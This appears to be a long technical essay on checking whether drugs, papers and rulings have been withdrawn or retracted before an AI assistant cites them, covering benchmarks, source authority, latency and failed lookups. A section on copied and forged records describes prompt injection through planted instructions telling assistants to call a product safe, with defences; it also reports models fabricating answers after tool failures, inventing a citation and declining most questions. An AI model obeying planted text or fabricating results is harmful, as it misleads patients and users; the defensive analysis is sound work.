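It is unclear what the auditor searched, because Osama and colleagues name the web search service Tavily in one passage and DrugBank in another. They wrote the questions from DrugBank. If the auditor used the same database, it had access to the source of the answer key, and an unsafe rate of 36 to 41% is surprisingly high. If it searched the web, the experiment provides little evidence of how well a registry lookup would work.

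The extractor would also cause problems outside the test. The condition may be enough for the auditor to distinguish bromfenac eye drops from the withdrawn painkiller, but the auditor cannot tell whether a patient taking acitretin for psoriasis lives in Amsterdam or Chicago.

The experiment also can't show that the draft is the best place for the check, because the models without the check had no search at all. For evidence, Osama and colleagues rely on a few exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini models that could browse the web. In one, GPT-5.3 wrote that the drug had been withdrawn but recommended it anyway. The model had found the right information but failed to use it, so a separate check on the draft might have caught the error.

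In another exchange, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose bromfenac, which the team counts as a mistake. But they describe the question once as about eye inflammation and once as about oral use. If it was about eye inflammation, bromfenac may have been a reasonable answer.

### What products offer in late 2026

Some research tools have added retraction data to their collections. After the tests in 2025, Consensus began combining retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch, its cofounder told MIT Technology Review. At the time, Ai2 said its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers.

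General assistants can now search many of these collections through connectors, which let a model query an outside service during a conversation. The companies' pages describe searching in detail but give very little information about status. According to Anthropic's page *Consensus*, the Consensus connector lets Claude search more than 400 million papers and see details such as the authors, journal, year, citation count, abstract and, when available, DOI. The page doesn't list retraction status. Consensus may remove retracted papers before Claude sees them, but a cautious developer would still use the DOI to check for retractions.

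Claude can also search PubMed directly. Anthropic's *Using the PubMed Connector in Claude* describes functions for finding papers, reading full texts where they are free, and turning a partial citation into a PubMed ID. The citation function would help a draft check identify a paper cited without a DOI. PubMed labels retracted papers, so the connector may well pass the label on, but Anthropic doesn't list retractions among the connector's features. Anthropic promises "real-time access to the latest available data" but also warns that the data may not be the most current.

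Elicit has had connectors for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini since July 2026. In August it launched a research agent that draws on regulatory databases as well as papers, clinical trials and patents, according to Elicit (2026). Access to those databases could help with drug questions, but none of Elicit's announcements from July to September describes a retraction check or a rule that the agent must look up every drug it recommends.

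Some assistants already query live registries for administrative work. Anthropic offers healthcare organizations connectors that let Claude check Medicare coverage requirements, look up diagnosis codes and verify healthcare providers in a national registry. A drug-status connector could work in much the same way, though matching would be harder because a provider has one registry number, while a drug name can refer to dozens of products.

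A source can also lose its standing after the user has read the answer, too late for a check on the draft to catch. Since September 30, 2026, Elicit's users have been able to schedule recurring tasks, such as a weekly search for new evidence on a topic. Elicit does not list retractions among its examples, but a user could presumably ask the agent to recheck the papers cited in an old report every week and send an email if a journal has retracted one.

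## Deciding which source to believe

A developer has to choose which source a status check consults, wherever the check runs. Calling a source "trusted" doesn't help much with this choice, because the word covers four properties: the authority to set a status, accuracy, up-to-date information and protection against tampering. A source can have any of these without the others.

An official source can be wrong. Only the EU can decide what its directives say, yet the official French text in Gracia's example gave the wrong storage period until the EU corrected it. A source without authority can also be accurate. Retraction Watch can't retract a paper, but its database lists many retractions that publishers never reported to Crossref.

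An exact copy of an article can look more current than it is. States Newsroom's *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy* (June 3, 2026) covered a dispute over the painkiller's label, which had not yet changed. The Highland County Press republished the article with the date June 19. A program that relied on the copy's date would treat the information about the label as 16 days newer than it was.

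A record protected against tampering can still be out of date. A digital signature can prove that a drug label came from its manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since, but the manufacturer may have issued a newer label.

A source is also authoritative only on certain questions. FDA decides what a US drug label must contain, so its records settle whether a label carries a particular warning. They can't settle in the same way whether the drug causes the harm described in the warning, because that depends on the evidence.

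### DrugClaw and its source ratings

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) presents DrugClaw, a system that answers questions about drugs mainly from a closed set of 57 database tools. The sources they cover include FDA labels, the Orange Book (FDA's list of approved products), DrugBank, and ChEMBL (a database of laboratory measurements). DrugClaw first converts drug names to a standard form, so that "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" lead to the same records. A model then chooses which databases to query, writes a short program for each query, and drafts an answer with a list of sources and the passages that support it.

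DrugClaw has two main modes. The linear mode makes one pass with 19 of the tools. The graph mode links records to claims, ranks them by relevance and by the authority of their source, and searches again if there seems to be too little evidence. If the databases still don't provide enough, it searches the web.

The team also built DrugAudit, a test of 3,772 questions that grades the sources as well as the answers. A citation gets a weight of 1.0 if it points to what the team considers a primary source, such as an FDA label or a PubMed paper. Curated databases such as DrugBank get 0.7, and secondary compilations such as LiverTox, a reference work on drugs that harm the liver, get 0.5. An answer's primary-source rate is the average weight of its citations, so an answer that cites an FDA label and LiverTox gets 0.75.

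Of the systems in the table, DrugClaw's graph mode had the highest primary-source rate, 0.918. A separate model assigned the answer scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give half credit for partly correct answers.

| System | Primary-source rate | Answer score | Score on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.918 | 0.685 | 0.318 |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.916 | 0.656 | 0.394 |
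| GPT-5-mini, no tools | 0.817 | 0.268 | Not reported |
| ToolUniverse | 0.796 | 0.146 | 0.131 |
| Biomni | 0.793 | 0.356 | 0.343 |
| GPT-5, no tools | 0.714 | 0.401 | 0.505 |
| DeepEvidence | 0.603 | 0.461 | 0.477 |

The primary-source rate is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Among DrugClaw's rivals, GPT-5-mini had the highest rate but the second-lowest answer score, even though it had no access to any database. DeepEvidence had the lowest rate and the best answers of the rivals. GPT-5-mini could reach a high rate because the rate depends only on the name of the cited database, and a model can write "FDA label" from memory. GPT-5-mini also declined to answer 74% of the questions, and the rate appears to cover only answers with citations.

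The formula can give full weight even to an invented citation, because it scores any citation to ChEMBL as 1.0. When asked how the heart drug amiodarone acts on a certain protein, Biomni reported a measurement and cited a ChEMBL record number that does not exist. (A separate score in DrugAudit does penalize invented citations.) Sources outside the team's list don't affect the result, so an answer that cites one FDA label and five blogs would also get 1.0.

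### Whether the test was fair

Most of the questions favored DrugClaw because Wang and colleagues fetched records with DrugClaw's own tools and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn them into questions. The answer was therefore usually in a database that DrugClaw could query, in a form that it could read. Its rivals used their own tools. On 751 drug-related questions from a medical exam, which were not written from these databases, DrugClaw's graph mode scored 92.0%. The best rivals scored 90.2%, a gap small enough to be chance, and GPT-5-mini scored 88.4% without any tools.

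The choice of weights matters less. When the team gave all the listed sources the same weight, DrugClaw's lead on a combined score for answers and sources shrank from 11.9 points to 8.7. A bigger problem is that the grading model returned no usable verdict on about half of the graph mode's answers, which the team left out of the answer score. Counting them as wrong lowers the graph mode's combined score from 0.632 to 0.504, slightly below GPT-5's 0.513. The linear mode stays ahead of GPT-5, at 0.548.

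DrugClaw also did badly on the yes-or-no questions that most resemble a status check, such as whether the label for clozapine, an antipsychotic, has a boxed warning for a dangerous loss of white blood cells. GPT-5, answering from memory, did better on these questions than either mode of DrugClaw. GPT-5 may have guessed some correctly, but a system with direct access to the labels should still have beaten it.

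The weights don't depend on a record's age, and DrugClaw's standard record format has no date field. An Injectafer label from before August 2026, which lacks the new boxed warning, would get the same weight of 1.0 as the current label.

A saved answer can go out of date within a day, as one of the team's own examples shows. The question was how many reports of nausea FDA's adverse-event database, FAERS, held for the heart drug atenolol. The saved answer was 7,618, but the database had since changed, and DrugClaw found 7,619. This difference hardly matters, and the grading allows for rounding. But if a company had withdrawn a drug between the two lookups, the grader would have marked the up-to-date answer wrong.

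The same example shows that an authoritative source does not guarantee an accurate answer. Biomni reported no cases of nausea for atenolol, and DeepEvidence reported 5,016,555, which is the total for all drugs. Both queried the FDA's data, but neither entered the drug's name in the form the database requires.

FAERS gets full weight in DrugAudit, although a report there doesn't show that the drug caused the harm. Patients, doctors and companies can report any problem that followed a drug, so someone who caught a stomach bug while taking atenolol could be counted. FAERS is the right source for counting reports. LiverTox is a better source for whether a drug damages the liver because it assesses the published evidence, but it gets half the weight. The team even accepts FAERS as the original source for questions drawn from SIDER, a side-effect database compiled largely from drug labels.

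For status checks, developers should therefore rank sources separately for each kind of question, and the software should record the date of each source.

### When authorities disagree: acetaminophen in pregnancy

A ranking of sources doesn't settle what to do when a regulator and the doctors who prescribe a drug disagree. This happened in September 2025 with acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol. Dolan (2026) recounts in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* that President Trump advised pregnant women against taking it, citing a risk of autism.

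On September 22 FDA announced that it had started the process of changing acetaminophen's label. It cited large studies that had found an association between taking the drug in pregnancy and autism or ADHD in children, and signs that the risk may be highest with long-term use. It acknowledged that nobody had established that the drug causes these conditions. FDA's commissioner wrote to doctors asking them to consider minimizing the drug's use for routine low-grade fevers, since most short-term fevers need no medication (Makary, 2025, *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy*).

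Obstetricians objected the same day. The president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) said the announcement was "not backed by the full body of scientific evidence", according to PBS. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine (SMFM), which represents specialists in high-risk pregnancies, repeated its advice that acetaminophen is appropriate for pain and fever.

SMFM set out its reasons in the *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Statement* (2026). Untreated fever can harm the fetus, especially in the first trimester, and the common alternatives also carry risks. In pooled studies, children whose mothers took acetaminophen were 1.2 to 1.3 times as likely to have ADHD and 1.1 to 1.2 times as likely to have autism. If 3% of unexposed children had one of these conditions, a relative risk of 1.2 would mean that 3.6% of exposed children had it.

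The drug may not cause even this small difference. Women take acetaminophen because they are ill or in pain, and the illness itself might affect the child. ADHD and autism also run in families. To account for this, researchers compare siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, and they generally find no link. These comparisons are not conclusive, because many studies rely on mothers' memories of what they took, and random errors in those memories can hide a real effect.

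Newer evidence favors the obstetricians. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) describes another sibling study with a reassuring result. In October 2026, Dolan reported on a review in which the apparent risk shrank when the reviewers excluded weaker studies.

The headlines overstate the disagreement between FDA and the obstetricians. Both say that causation is unproven. Makary called acetaminophen the safest over-the-counter option in pregnancy, and SMFM recommends the lowest effective dose for the shortest time. They disagree mainly about whether a possible risk justifies leaving a mild fever untreated, and whether the label should mention that risk.

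The label had not changed by June 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. FDA's proposals can take years to become requirements, if they ever do. In June 2024, FDA proposed a mandatory warning about rare skin reactions to acetaminophen, using wording it had already recommended in 2017 (FDA, 2024). An assistant that checked the label the day after the September announcement should have reported that FDA had started to change the warning and that the existing label still applied.

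### Three ways to handle the disagreement

For the content of a label, following the regulator is clearly right, and the policy is easy for an assistant to apply and for a user to verify. It is harder to apply to medical advice, because official statements can conflict. On the same day, the president told pregnant women to avoid the drug, while FDA called it reasonable "in certain scenarios" in a press release and the safest over-the-counter option in a letter to doctors. The consumer group Public Citizen considered the letter more responsible than the press release.

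A regulator can also change its position without much new data. Tylenol's maker, Kenvue, argued that as recently as August 2025 FDA had found no support for a causal link to autism, according to KFF Health News' *Tylenol Maker Goes On Offensive, Says Autism Warning Shouldn’t Be On Label*. Kenvue has an obvious interest in saying so, but Consultant360's *Federal Officials Plan Label Change on the Risk of Acetaminophen Use* reports that the review officials cited in September pooled more than 40 existing studies.

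Such messages can change what doctors do. The Highland County Press article cites a study in *The Lancet* that found emergency-department orders of acetaminophen for pregnant patients fell by 10% in the months after the FDA's announcement. An assistant that repeated the announcement without the objections could add to that effect.

Another policy is to report the disagreement and let the user decide. This tells the user about the dispute without requiring the assistant to judge the science. But a pregnant woman with a fever at two in the morning needs to know what to do, and giving both sides equal space could suggest that the evidence is evenly split.

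Counting the organizations on each side would not fix this. Live Science lists the World Health Organization, the American Academy of Pediatrics and Canada's obstetricians among those who rejected the president's claim. Their agreement carries some weight because each has its own experts, but they were judging largely the same studies. Copies of a source add no evidence. For example, FDA's press release also appears on Drugs.com as *FDA Responds to Evidence of Possible Association Between Autism and Acetaminophen Use* (2025), and software that treated the copy as independent confirmation would count FDA twice.

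The third option is for the assistant to weigh the evidence itself. For acetaminophen, this would probably give the best answer, because the sibling studies address the main weakness of the earlier ones. But this option also depends most on the model's judgment. The offline models in Thelwall's test reported errors in nearly every paper they read. Newer models are very likely better, but a user can't easily tell when one has misjudged the science.

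A regulator or a company may also have unpublished data. Before Ipsen withdrew Tazverik, an assistant could not have found in the published studies how many patients in the ongoing trial had developed new blood cancers. When a company withdraws a drug or tells patients to stop taking it, an assistant should tell the user, even if the published studies look good.

In a dispute like the one over acetaminophen, it seems best for the assistant to take the label's status from FDA, report the disagreement briefly and say which way the evidence points. It might tell the woman with the fever that FDA has raised a possible link with autism but has not shown that the drug causes it, that obstetricians still recommend acetaminophen as the first choice, and that sibling studies generally find no link. It should then suggest the lowest dose that works and advise her to call her doctor if the fever worries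 her.

### Copied and forged records

Even when the assistant has chosen the right authority, it may read someone else's copy of that authority's document. SMFM's statement cites a 2015 FDA safety notice through a PDF on an Italian website. The copy is probably faithful, but it wouldn't change if FDA revised the notice, and a reader who has only the PDF can't tell whether anyone has edited it.

Someone could exploit this, for example with a fake recall notice that hurts a competitor or an altered label that leaves out a warning. A forged record only has to appear in the search results and look official enough for the assistant to use it, even if an expert would recognize it as fake.

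A record can also contain instructions aimed at the model, such as a sentence telling AI assistants to describe a product as safe. This is called prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and doesn't always distinguish them. Official registries can contain such instructions too, because outsiders write much of their content, such as the unreviewed drug labels on DailyMed.

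### Defenses against tampering

The simplest defense is to fix the registry's address in the software, so that the model can't pick a lookalike site from search results. DrugClaw's closed set of tools works this way, but its graph mode also searched the web on 24% of the DrugAudit questions. On those questions, 62% of its citations matched the reference sources or answers, compared with 88% on the rest. Part of the gap exists because those questions were harder, since the system searched the web only when its databases were insufficient. Without web search, though, it might find nothing about a newly approved drug that the databases don't yet cover.

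Structured fields limit what a record can pass on to the model. To check for a retraction, ordinary code can read only the DOI, the type of notice and the date, so hidden instructions in the title or the notice would never reach the model. The code should treat an unknown value as a failed lookup, because otherwise a misspelling like Crossref's "retration" would count as no retraction. This defense works less well for drug warnings, where the model has to read the wording. DrugClaw's records also combine structured fields with free text.

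Signing protects a record after it leaves the registry. The registry signs each record with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record is genuine and unaltered. The signature should also cover the date and an expiry time. Otherwise an attacker could supply a record from before a drug's withdrawal, and its signature would still be valid. Signing doesn't help if a company submits false information to the registry, because the registry would sign that too.

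When the model has to read free text, the software should treat the text only as data. It can mark the record as quoted material and pass it to a separate model that can't open links, send messages or run code. That model might be allowed to return only "withdrawn", "on the market" or "unclear". Malicious text could still make it return the wrong answer, but could not make the assistant do anything else.

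DrugClaw puts similar limits on the programs its model writes to query databases. The programs can't open files, can import only four standard Python modules, and stop when a timer runs out. These limits protect the computer from harmful code, but they don't prevent a misleading passage in a record from reaching the model that writes the answer.

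## Delay, failed lookups and when a check is worth it

A status check makes the user wait, usually costs money, and sometimes fails. Whether it is worth making depends on how likely the status is to have changed and how much harm an outdated answer could do.

### What a lookup costs

The registry request is often the quickest part of a check. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) timed 30 calls to public web services and 50 to a language model. The median web call took 0.97 seconds and the median model call 4.23 seconds. In a larger sample, from customer-service agents, the model took about 2.7 seconds per call.

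An assistant that browses the web can take far longer. In *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026), a Google search took an average of about 80 seconds because the agent then opened several pages. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), visiting a web page took between 5 and 114 seconds, depending on the model. But *JS²* (2026) found that the model itself accounted for 60% to 72% of total time on three sets of web-search questions. The systems probably differed in how many pages they read. A registry lookup fetches one record, so about a second seems a fair estimate, though none of these studies timed a retraction or drug registry.

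Extra model calls usually add a longer delay. In Sreenivasa's larger sample, the wait depended on how much the model wrote, not how much it read. Each call took about a second to start, plus roughly a second for every 50 tokens (word fragments) of output. A one-word verdict such as "withdrawn" therefore takes little more than a second, while rewriting a 500-token answer takes about 11 seconds.

The drug check by Osama and colleagues needs at least four model calls for a medical question. At 2.7 seconds each, the calls would take about 11 seconds, or about 35 seconds if the system used all three retries, not counting the searches.

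Wang and colleagues measured the total time taken to answer each drug question. A model without tools answered in 3 to 7 seconds. DrugClaw's linear mode took a median of 14 seconds and made 2.4 database calls per question, while its graph mode took 46 seconds and made 5.1.

Fees are small except in law, where a commercial service may charge up to $100 for a single query. DrugClaw cost about 1.2 cents per question in linear mode and 2.5 cents in graph mode. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent per search. Crossref and openFDA are free.

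A rate limit caps how many requests a registry accepts from one customer in a given period. This becomes a problem when many people use an assistant at once, because they may all share one allowance. Once it runs out, the registry refuses further requests for a while. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that agents tested on live servers run into such limits.

Retrying helps when a fault is brief, such as a timeout, but only prolongs the wait when the fault is lasting. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four AI agents. When the fault was permanent, agents that repeated the failing call three or more times reached the right answer in only 11% of runs. One or two quick retries are probably enough.

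### Ways to avoid the wait

A developer can avoid most of this delay by fetching records before the user asks or while the model is still writing. Each method limits how outdated the status can be.

| Method | Added wait for the user | How old the status can be, beyond the registry's own delay |
|---|---|---|
| Live lookup | About a second, plus any model calls | Seconds |
| Live lookup in parallel with the draft | Often none | Seconds |
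| Cache with an expiry time | None if someone has asked recently | Up to the expiry time |
| Local copy | Milliseconds | Up to the time between downloads |
| Subscription to changes | Milliseconds | Minutes, unless a message gets lost |

A local copy works well for retractions. A program can search the Retraction Watch file almost instantly, and nightly downloads keep the copy at most about a day old. A day's delay hardly matters when journals take years to retract a paper, but it matters more for a drug withdrawn with immediate effect, like Tazverik.

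A cache stores the results of earlier lookups and reuses them until they expire. With a six-hour expiry, the first person to ask about a drug waits for a live lookup, and anyone who asks within that period gets the stored record. A "no change found" result should expire sooner than a "withdrawn" result, because products rarely return after a withdrawal and a missed withdrawal is usually the more dangerous error.

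Osama and colleagues suggest "semantic caching", which reuses a stored result when a new question resembles an earlier one. This seems risky for status checks because a question about bromfenac eye drops looks much like one about bromfenac capsules, but the two need different answers. Storing each record under an exact product code is safer.

The software can also run a lookup while the model is working. Normally, a search agent's model waits for each search to finish before it continues. *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design* (2025) describes a system that starts likely searches early, which made the agent up to 1.65 times as fast. Status checks are especially easy to start early because the user's question often names the drug. If the lookup takes one second and drafting the answer takes four, the user waits longer only when the registry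 shows a change. However, some early lookups turn out to be unnecessary.

With a subscription, the registry sends each change to the developer, who updates the local copy immediately, but not every registry offers this. A lost message can leave a record wrong indefinitely, so the developer still needs to download the full registry from time to time.

None of these methods can make up for a slow registry. Even an hourly copy of openFDA's weekly labels may be a week behind.

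### When a lookup fails

When a lookup fails, a system can fail open, answering as if nothing were wrong, or fail closed, withholding the answer. The auditor built by Osama and colleagues fails open, since it can treat a search with no results as a sign of safety.

Software can choose between the two only if it detects that the lookup failed, and models don't do this reliably. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models faulty tools. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates their ability to detect failures, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

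In a similar experiment, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the faulty tool returned. The agents invented an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned part of the data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. The last two rates are close, but confusing an empty result with a failure is serious in a status check, because an empty result normally means that no change is on record. When a lookup fails, the software should therefore return "lookup failed" to the model, never an empty list.

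Registries don't always report a failure. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 accepted at least one without an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted everything it should have excluded, in the worst case giving a total 691 times too large. In a retraction check, this fault might make every paper appear retracted. Of the 14 databases the team could test for it, six returned fewer records than requested without any warning, which could hide the relevant record.

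A developer can catch many such faults by regularly looking up one paper known to be retracted, such as Wakefield's, and one known to be valid. If either result is wrong, the software should treat the registry as unavailable.

Dip and colleagues also tested what to do once software has detected a fault. They asked seven open models to count records in a catalogue whose filters failed silently. Without any safeguard, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. Warning the model reduced this only to 70.1%. Withholding the suspect number, or failing closed, reduced it to 1.7%, but the models then mostly answered that they could not determine the count.

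When a lookup fails, a general assistant would often be overreacting if it withheld the whole answer. It can answer and say that it could not check the current status, or it can use yesterday's copy of the registry and give the date. Withholding the answer makes more sense when software acts on it directly, for example by renewing a prescription that no one reviews.

### Why browsers moved away from live checks

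Browser makers have dealt with the same problem on a much larger scale. A secure website sends each visitor's browser a certificate, a file that confirms the site's identity. If someone steals the site's secret key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke the certificate. For years, browsers checked for revocation by querying the authority's live service through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

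Browsers often failed open, meaning they loaded the page even if the status service didn't reply. Otherwise, an outage at one certificate authority could have blocked every site that used its certificates. But an attacker who can impersonate a website can usually block the status request too, so the check tended to fail when it mattered. In *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, Helme recalls publishing a post in 2017 titled "Revocation is broken" and another in 2020 on why checking was pointless.

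Live checks have also caused problems without an attack. In November 2020, in an incident Helme mentions, many Macs were slow to open apps because Apple's status server was responding slowly, while Macs that were offline opened them normally. Failing open did not help because the software kept waiting for a reply. An assistant therefore needs a short time limit on its lookups.

Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its live OCSP service on August 6, 2025. It had more than 387 million valid certificates when heise online covered its plans in *Schedule published*. Earlier in 2025, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

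The main reason for the shutdown was privacy. From each request, the authority could see which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Aas points out that even if the authority did not keep this information, a court or government could compel it to. Running the service also took considerable resources every year.

Let's Encrypt now publishes downloadable lists of revoked certificates. Browser makers can compress these lists and send them to users, so a browser can check a certificate without telling anyone which site the user is visiting. Google's certificate authority postponed ending its own live checks until May 1, 2026, because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

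Short certificate lifetimes also limit the damage from a missed revocation, because a stolen certificate stops working fairly soon even if a browser never learns that the authority revoked it. Let's Encrypt's certificates have traditionally lasted 90 days, and de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* reports on its move to 45.

This history favors local copies for assistants too, but the comparison has limits:

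- **Attackers:** Someone with a stolen key wants the check to fail. Usually nobody gains from blocking a lookup for a retracted paper, so most failures are accidental. If 1% of lookups fail at random, failing open loses only about 1% of the benefit.
- **Expiry:** Papers and rulings have no expiry date. If a check misses a retraction, an assistant might repeat the paper's findings for decades.
- **Matching:** A certificate has a serial number and is either revoked or not. A drug's status is rarely that simple.
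- **Privacy:** A drug registry sees the assistant's server, not the user's address. The risk is therefore smaller, although a query about a rare drug or an obscure court case could still reveal something.
- **Available lists:** Overruled court decisions have no free, complete list to download.

A browser must either load the page or block it, but an assistant can answer part of a question and say what it could not check.

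### A rule for deciding when to check

A check prevents harm only if several things go right. The status must have changed without the model noticing, the registry must have recorded the change, the software must find the right record, and the answer must reflect it. Multiplying these chances by the harm avoided gives the expected benefit of a check. The check is worth making if this exceeds the cost of the lookup plus the expected harm from false alarms:

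p × r × m × u × L > c + f × H

The table applies the rule to two questions. One person asks whether a prescription drug suits their condition. Another wants to settle an argument about whether soy labels change how food tastes. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Quantity | Drug question, live lookup | Trivia question, live lookup | Trivia question, local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: chance of an unnoticed change | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
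| r: share of changes the registry covers | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| m: chance of matching the right record | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| u: uptake, or how often the answer reflects the result | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| L: harm avoided | $5,000 | $1 | $1 |
| **Expected benefit** | **$1.71** | **$0.00024** | **$0.00024** |
| c: cost of the lookup | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.00003 |
| f: false-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
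| H: harm from a false alarm | $200 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| **Expected cost** | **$0.26** | **$0.06** | **$0.00013** |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No | Yes, narrowly |

The six-cent lookup roughly matches DrugClaw's linear mode, which would take nine extra seconds of the user's time, valued at $20 an hour, and about a cent in fees. The local copy adds only a few milliseconds of waiting, not counting the developer's work to set it up.

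For the drug question, a live check is worth making even if the chance of an unnoticed change is only 1 in 13,000. For the trivia question, the harm from waiting one second is over 20 times the harm the check would prevent on average. Checking a local copy shortens the wait enough to make the check worthwhile, even though retractions are no more common or harmful.

In the drug example, false alarms account for $0.20 of the $0.26 expected cost, more than delay does. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the expected cost would be $2.06 and the check would do more harm than good. Tests by Thelwall and by Metze's team found rates from about 0.1% to almost 18%, though neither used a registry, so a developer should measure this rate before adding a check.

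If models failed to use nine out of ten lookup results, the expected benefit of the drug check would fall to $0.21, less than the check costs. Getting models to use more of the results may therefore be worth more than a faster registry.

The same numbers apply when a lookup fails. Answering the drug question unchecked risks an average loss of $2.50 (p multiplied by L), so the assistant should withhold the answer only if it is worth less than that to the user. Most medical answers are probably worth more, so the assistant should usually answer and say that the check failed.

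The rule treats the chances as independent, although an obscure drug may be both harder to match and less likely to have an up-to-date record. It also uses average harm, which hides the difference between a slightly outdated warning and a fatal mistake. Nobody can estimate these numbers well for a single question, so the rule is more useful for choosing which types of questions to check.

### Who decides when to check

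A developer can let the model decide when to search or write a fixed rule, such as checking every drug. Models are fairly good at deciding to search when a question obviously calls for current information. Kale tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, such as who currently runs a company. In the latest version of the study, with tests from August 2026, the models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions. Every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

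They also searched often when they didn't strictly need to. On 783 questions about older facts, GPT-5-mini searched on 78% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87%. Many of these searches were useful, since the two models answered only 52% and 41% of the questions correctly from memory. The study's counts for the two larger models contradict the accuracy figures for those models, so it is unclear how often searching helped them.

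Kale also tested a fixed procedure that ran a Google search for each of the 288 questions and gave the model a summary of the top two results. Accuracy rose from 61–71% to 85–91%. Skipped searches explain only part of this 19- to 25-point improvement, because the models had skipped the search on at most 12.5% of questions. The procedure also used a different search engine and wrote its queries differently. Still, the result supports letting software control searches that the answer depends on.

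A question about a retracted paper rarely contains a time cue such as "current" or "now", and models can be less likely to search without one. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked models about facts from news articles published in November 2025, after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but on only 77% to 82% of the others.

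Mistral Small searched on 20% of the questions, and on 2% of those without a time cue. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39. When it didn't, it often answered that it lacked enough information, even though it had a search tool. These results are preliminary because the team ran each question only once and the models did not all receive the same instructions. Mistral Small's instructions, unlike GPT-5 mini's, discouraged unnecessary searches.

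Status checks are probably harder to trigger than these searches. The news questions concerned recent events, while someone who asks about soy labels may not know that the answer depends on a paper's current status. No study seems to have measured how often models check on their own whether a source has been retracted.

A fixed topic trigger, like the router Osama and colleagues use, does not depend on time cues. Their router saves time on non-medical questions, but it adds a model call to every question, and they do not report how often it misroutes one. Ordinary code could instead look for drug names, DOIs and case names in the question and the draft. This would be faster and easier to test, but it would miss claims that name no source and trigger needless lookups for questions such as who invented aspirin.

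The two approaches also work together. Fixed triggers can guarantee a check for drugs and cited papers, and the model can still search when something else looks out of date.

### The four answers under the rule

Whether an assistant should check every time depends mainly on how much delay a lookup adds. It can reasonably check every paper it cites if it has a local copy of the retraction data, but many live lookups wouldn't be worth the wait. An answer that cites ten papers is also about ten times as likely to contain a false retraction warning as an answer that cites one.

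A policy of checking only when the stakes are high suits live lookups much better. Drug questions are the clearest case, because a mistake can cause serious harm and a drug can be withdrawn on any day. Developers should set this policy by topic, since a model that assesses the stakes itself may miss a danger in a casually worded question.

If a collection is cleaned or labeled in advance, each check takes almost no work and the user doesn't have to wait. Under the rule, this is therefore worth doing even for trivial questions, as long as the matching is accurate. Drugs that a model recommends from memory would still need a separate check.

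Leaving the check to the user is rarely cheaper. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, two minutes of searching costs about 67 cents, ten times as much as the live lookup in the example. The user also has to suspect a problem first, and most users have no reason to.

Lawyers are the main exception. Suppose that one ruling in 100 had lost its standing unnoticed and that checking such a ruling led to a corrected answer 70% of the time. A $100 query would then be worth making only if the mistake would cost more than about $14,000, and false alarms would raise that threshold. A lawyer who already subscribes to a citator can run the same check at little extra cost, so the assistant should list the rulings it relies on and say that it has not checked whether they are still good law.

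## Whether models act on the status they retrieve

A status check is useful only if the model acts on the result. The drug example assumed an uptake of 80%, but nobody seems to have measured uptake for a retraction database or a drug registry. The closest evidence comes from several 2026 studies in which researchers gave models an outdated document, a correction or a line about a document's status, and recorded their answers. The results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the wording and placement of the status.

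### Outdated documents can overturn correct answers

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests whether a model that knows the current answer will abandon it after reading an outdated document. It uses 317 reversals of official advice or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. Each case has a question, the current and old answers, and one short document supporting each answer.

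The model first answers without a document. If it is right, it answers again with the outdated document in the prompt. The first measure, P, is the share of these correct answers that the document overturns:

P = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ*], summed over every question i in E

E is the set of questions the model answered correctly on its own, and |E| is the number of those questions. ŷᵢ is the model's answer after reading the outdated document, and yᵢ* is the current correct answer. The bracket counts as 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. P excludes questions the model got wrong from the start, so it measures only the harm done by the document. An unclear answer counts as wrong.

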